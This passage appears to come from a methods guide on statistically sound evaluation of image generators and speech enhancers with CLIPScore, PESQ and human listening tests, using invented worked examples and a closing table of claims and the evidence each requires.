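Pairing makes the comparison more precise because some prompts give low cosines with any image, and subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. If each model's scores also have a standard deviation of 3.0 and the team treats the two sets as unrelated groups, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.88 and includes zero. With several seeds per prompt, the team should average over the seeds before taking the differences, because four images for each of 300 prompts are not 1,200 independent tests.

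The bootstrap is another way to get the interval. A program draws 300 prompts at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap also works for rankings. Hu and colleagues resampled their images of Chinese poems this way, and the generator with the best human ratings came first in 99% of the samples.

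The team then shows people the two images for 100 of the prompts, without naming the models, and asks which matches the prompt better.

| | People preferred B | People preferred A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B had the higher CLIPScore | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| A had the higher CLIPScore | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

People preferred the image with the higher score 54 times (30 + 24). The 95% interval is about 44% to 64%, so on this material CLIPScore may predict people's preferences no better than chance.

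The first result still correctly shows that B would probably have the higher average CLIPScore on other prompts of the same kind. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts and images the team got. A higher score might still not mean a better match, and using more prompts would not reduce that risk.

The gap is also small compared with the variation between prompts. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 3.0 means that B has the higher score on about 55% of prompts. Suppose people agree with the score 54% of the time, whichever model it favours. They would then prefer B on

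0.55 × 0.54 + 0.45 × 0.46 = 50.4%

of prompts. Even if the true agreement were 64%, at the top of the interval, the figure would be only 51.4%.

Zhang and Wan, using the question-answering metric VQAScore, also found that a model can have a significantly better average without scoring higher on most prompts. PixArt-Sigma averaged significantly higher than Stable Diffusion XL (87.16 against 86.01), but it scored higher on only 49% of the prompts, while Stable Diffusion XL scored higher on 50%. Papers should report this share beside the average, because a few very bad images can produce most of a difference in averages.

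The 100 pairs do not show that the models are equally good either. People preferred B 51 times, and with an interval of about 41% to 61%, they could still favor either model overall. The team would need about 190 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and about 780 pairs if the true preference were 55%. It could also use a question-answering metric to look for specific faults, after checking that metric on the same 100 pairs. For now, the team can say that B has a slightly higher CLIPScore and that people have not shown a preference.

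### How certain a single CLIPScore is

The intervals above describe averages over many prompts. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, estimate the uncertainty of the score for one image and one text. They make several versions of the image with random patches hidden and several versions of the text with random content words hidden, then calculate the score for every pairing. If the scores vary widely, the original score depends on a few details and is less certain.

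The program summarises these scores with a normal curve cut off at the limits of the CLIPScore scale, and widens or narrows the curve by a factor. Researchers choose the factor using captions that people have rated, so that wide intervals go with large errors. A single factor for all captions can improve the correlation between width and error only because the cut-off makes some intervals change proportionally more than others.

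Gomes and colleagues tested two sizes of CLIP on four caption datasets. Choosing the factor raised the correlation between width and error in seven of the eight cases, for example from 0.22 to 0.36 with the smaller model on the VICR dataset. In the eighth, it fell from 0.24 to 0.23. The scores' agreement with people also dropped slightly, by at most 0.016 in Kendall's τ.

These correlations are too modest for the intervals to be read as ordinary confidence intervals. The method does not guarantee that a human rating will fall inside the interval 95% of the time, since CLIPScore and the ratings are on different scales. A practical use would be to have people check the images with the widest intervals first. A score with a narrow interval can still be wrong, because if CLIP is consistently insensitive to the number of cubes, hiding patches may barely change the score.

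The same masking can help find the word that is wrong. If the score rises when the program hides "bicycle", the image may not show one. On a set of generated images and their prompts, the better version found about 64% of the mismatched words, but only 32% of the words it flagged were mismatched. On captions with one wrong noun, it located the error 51% of the time, compared with 84% for the best earlier method. Gomes and colleagues tested only English, and the method works poorly for texts of one or two words because there are so few words to hide.

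### Two speech enhancers

This example is also invented, but it follows the design that de Oliveira and colleagues used to study training on PESQ. Enhancers C and D were trained on the same collection of noisy speech. The team tests them on 800 recordings from that collection (the matched set) and 800 from a collection new to both (the unfamiliar set). It calculates wideband PESQ (P.862.2 without Corrigendum 2) with the Python package *pesq* 0.0.4.

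| | Matched, C | Matched, D | Unfamiliar, C | Unfamiliar, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 3.10 | 3.25 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| POLQA, valid files only | 4.20 | 4.22 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| SCOREQ, without reference | 4.30 | 4.30 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Words wrong | 8.0% | 8.1% | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| Pairs won with listeners | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

On the matched set alone, D looks better by 0.15 PESQ points. If the differences between paired files have a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval is about 0.12 to 0.18, so chance does not explain the gap. The other metrics hardly change, and on the unfamiliar set C scores better on all of them. These metrics are useful here because they fail in different ways. SCOREQ does not need the original, and the word errors show damage to the content. The composite measures CSIG, CBAK and COVL would have added little because they depend heavily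 on PESQ.

POLQA needs a minimum length of speech, and only 450 of the matched files meet it, compared with 780 of the unfamiliar ones. The team applies the length rule to the clean originals, so both enhancers are scored on the same files, and it reports the number of valid files beside the score. It also recalculates PESQ on the 450 files. If D's lead there is only 0.06, its lead on the 350 short files must be about 0.27, because (450 × 0.06 + 350 × 0.27)/800 is about 0.15, its lead over all 800 files. In that case, POLQA's small difference is consistent with PESQ, and most of D's PESQ gain comes from short clips, for which PESQ is least reliable.

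A file that is too short differs from one on which an enhancer fails. If D returns silence for ten recordings, leaving them out would hide a serious fault, so the team should count such failures separately for each system.

For the listening test, the team picks 100 recordings at random from each set, excluding clips under three seconds, and sets all versions to the same loudness. Listeners hear C and D unlabeled and in random order, then choose the one that sounds better overall. Five people judge each pair, and the majority decides. De Oliveira and colleagues added eight pairs to each session for training and attention checks. Their experts judged 30 recordings from each set in a soundproof booth.

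On the matched set, D wins 52 of 100 pairs, which is compatible with no preference. On the unfamiliar set, it wins 38. If listeners had no preference, a result at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The team can report that D has a higher PESQ on familiar material and that listeners preferred C on unfamiliar material. If D's training included a PESQ loss, the team should report that too.

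### Close results and what to report

A non-significant result does not prove that two systems are equal, though researchers often treat it as proof. Jiang and colleagues compared their codec at 0.5 kbps with four others at 1.5 or 2 kbps. They found no significant difference in listeners' preferences (p between 0.28 and 0.89) and concluded that the quality was comparable. Cooper and colleagues advise caution with such claims, because a small or easy test can miss a real difference. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example a preference of 55% to 45%, and to claim equality only if the whole confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. Testing on difficult sentences also helps, since two systems may sound alike on easy ones.

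For opinion scores and MUSHRA ratings, Cooper and colleagues recommend rank-based statistical tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test when both systems processed the same sentences. For choices between two versions, they suggest a binomial test or an interval for the share of wins.

Their list of what to report about a listening test covers the number of listeners, recordings per system and ratings per recording, as well as the question, the scale and the statistical test. Image papers need the same information, along with how well the raters agreed. Of the 20 papers with human evaluation that Otani and colleagues surveyed, only four gave the number of ratings per image. The output of a learned predictor should be labeled "predicted MOS", because no listener gave that rating. Papers should also name the CLIP backbone and scale for CLIPScore, or the version and program for PESQ.

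### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | What the score can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| B has a higher CLIPScore than A | The paired difference, with its interval | The backbone, scale, prompts and seeds |
| B follows prompts better | Supporting evidence, if CLIPScore agrees with people on these prompts | Blind human judgements of the match, and checks on counts, colours and positions |
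| B's images are more realistic or attractive | Nothing direct | A separate question to people about each quality |
| B illustrates similes or poems better | A check for objects that should be visible | People's judgements of meaning and emotion, with a written rubric |
| D stays closer to the original recording | PESQ, with its version named | A second reference-based metric, and a check on the words and the speaker's voice |
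| D sounds better | Supporting evidence, if D was not trained on PESQ and PESQ agrees with listeners on this type of system | A blind listening test on matched and unfamiliar recordings |
| D makes speech easier to understand | Very little | People's transcriptions, or a recogniser whose results follow theirs |
| A synthetic voice sounds natural | Nothing, because PESQ has no valid original | A listening test with human recordings included, and a check for wrong words |
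| D beats all earlier systems | A ranking, if one program scored every system | The earlier systems' output in the same listening test |
| Two systems are equally good | An interval for the difference in score | A limit set in advance, and enough human judgements to place the whole interval inside it |
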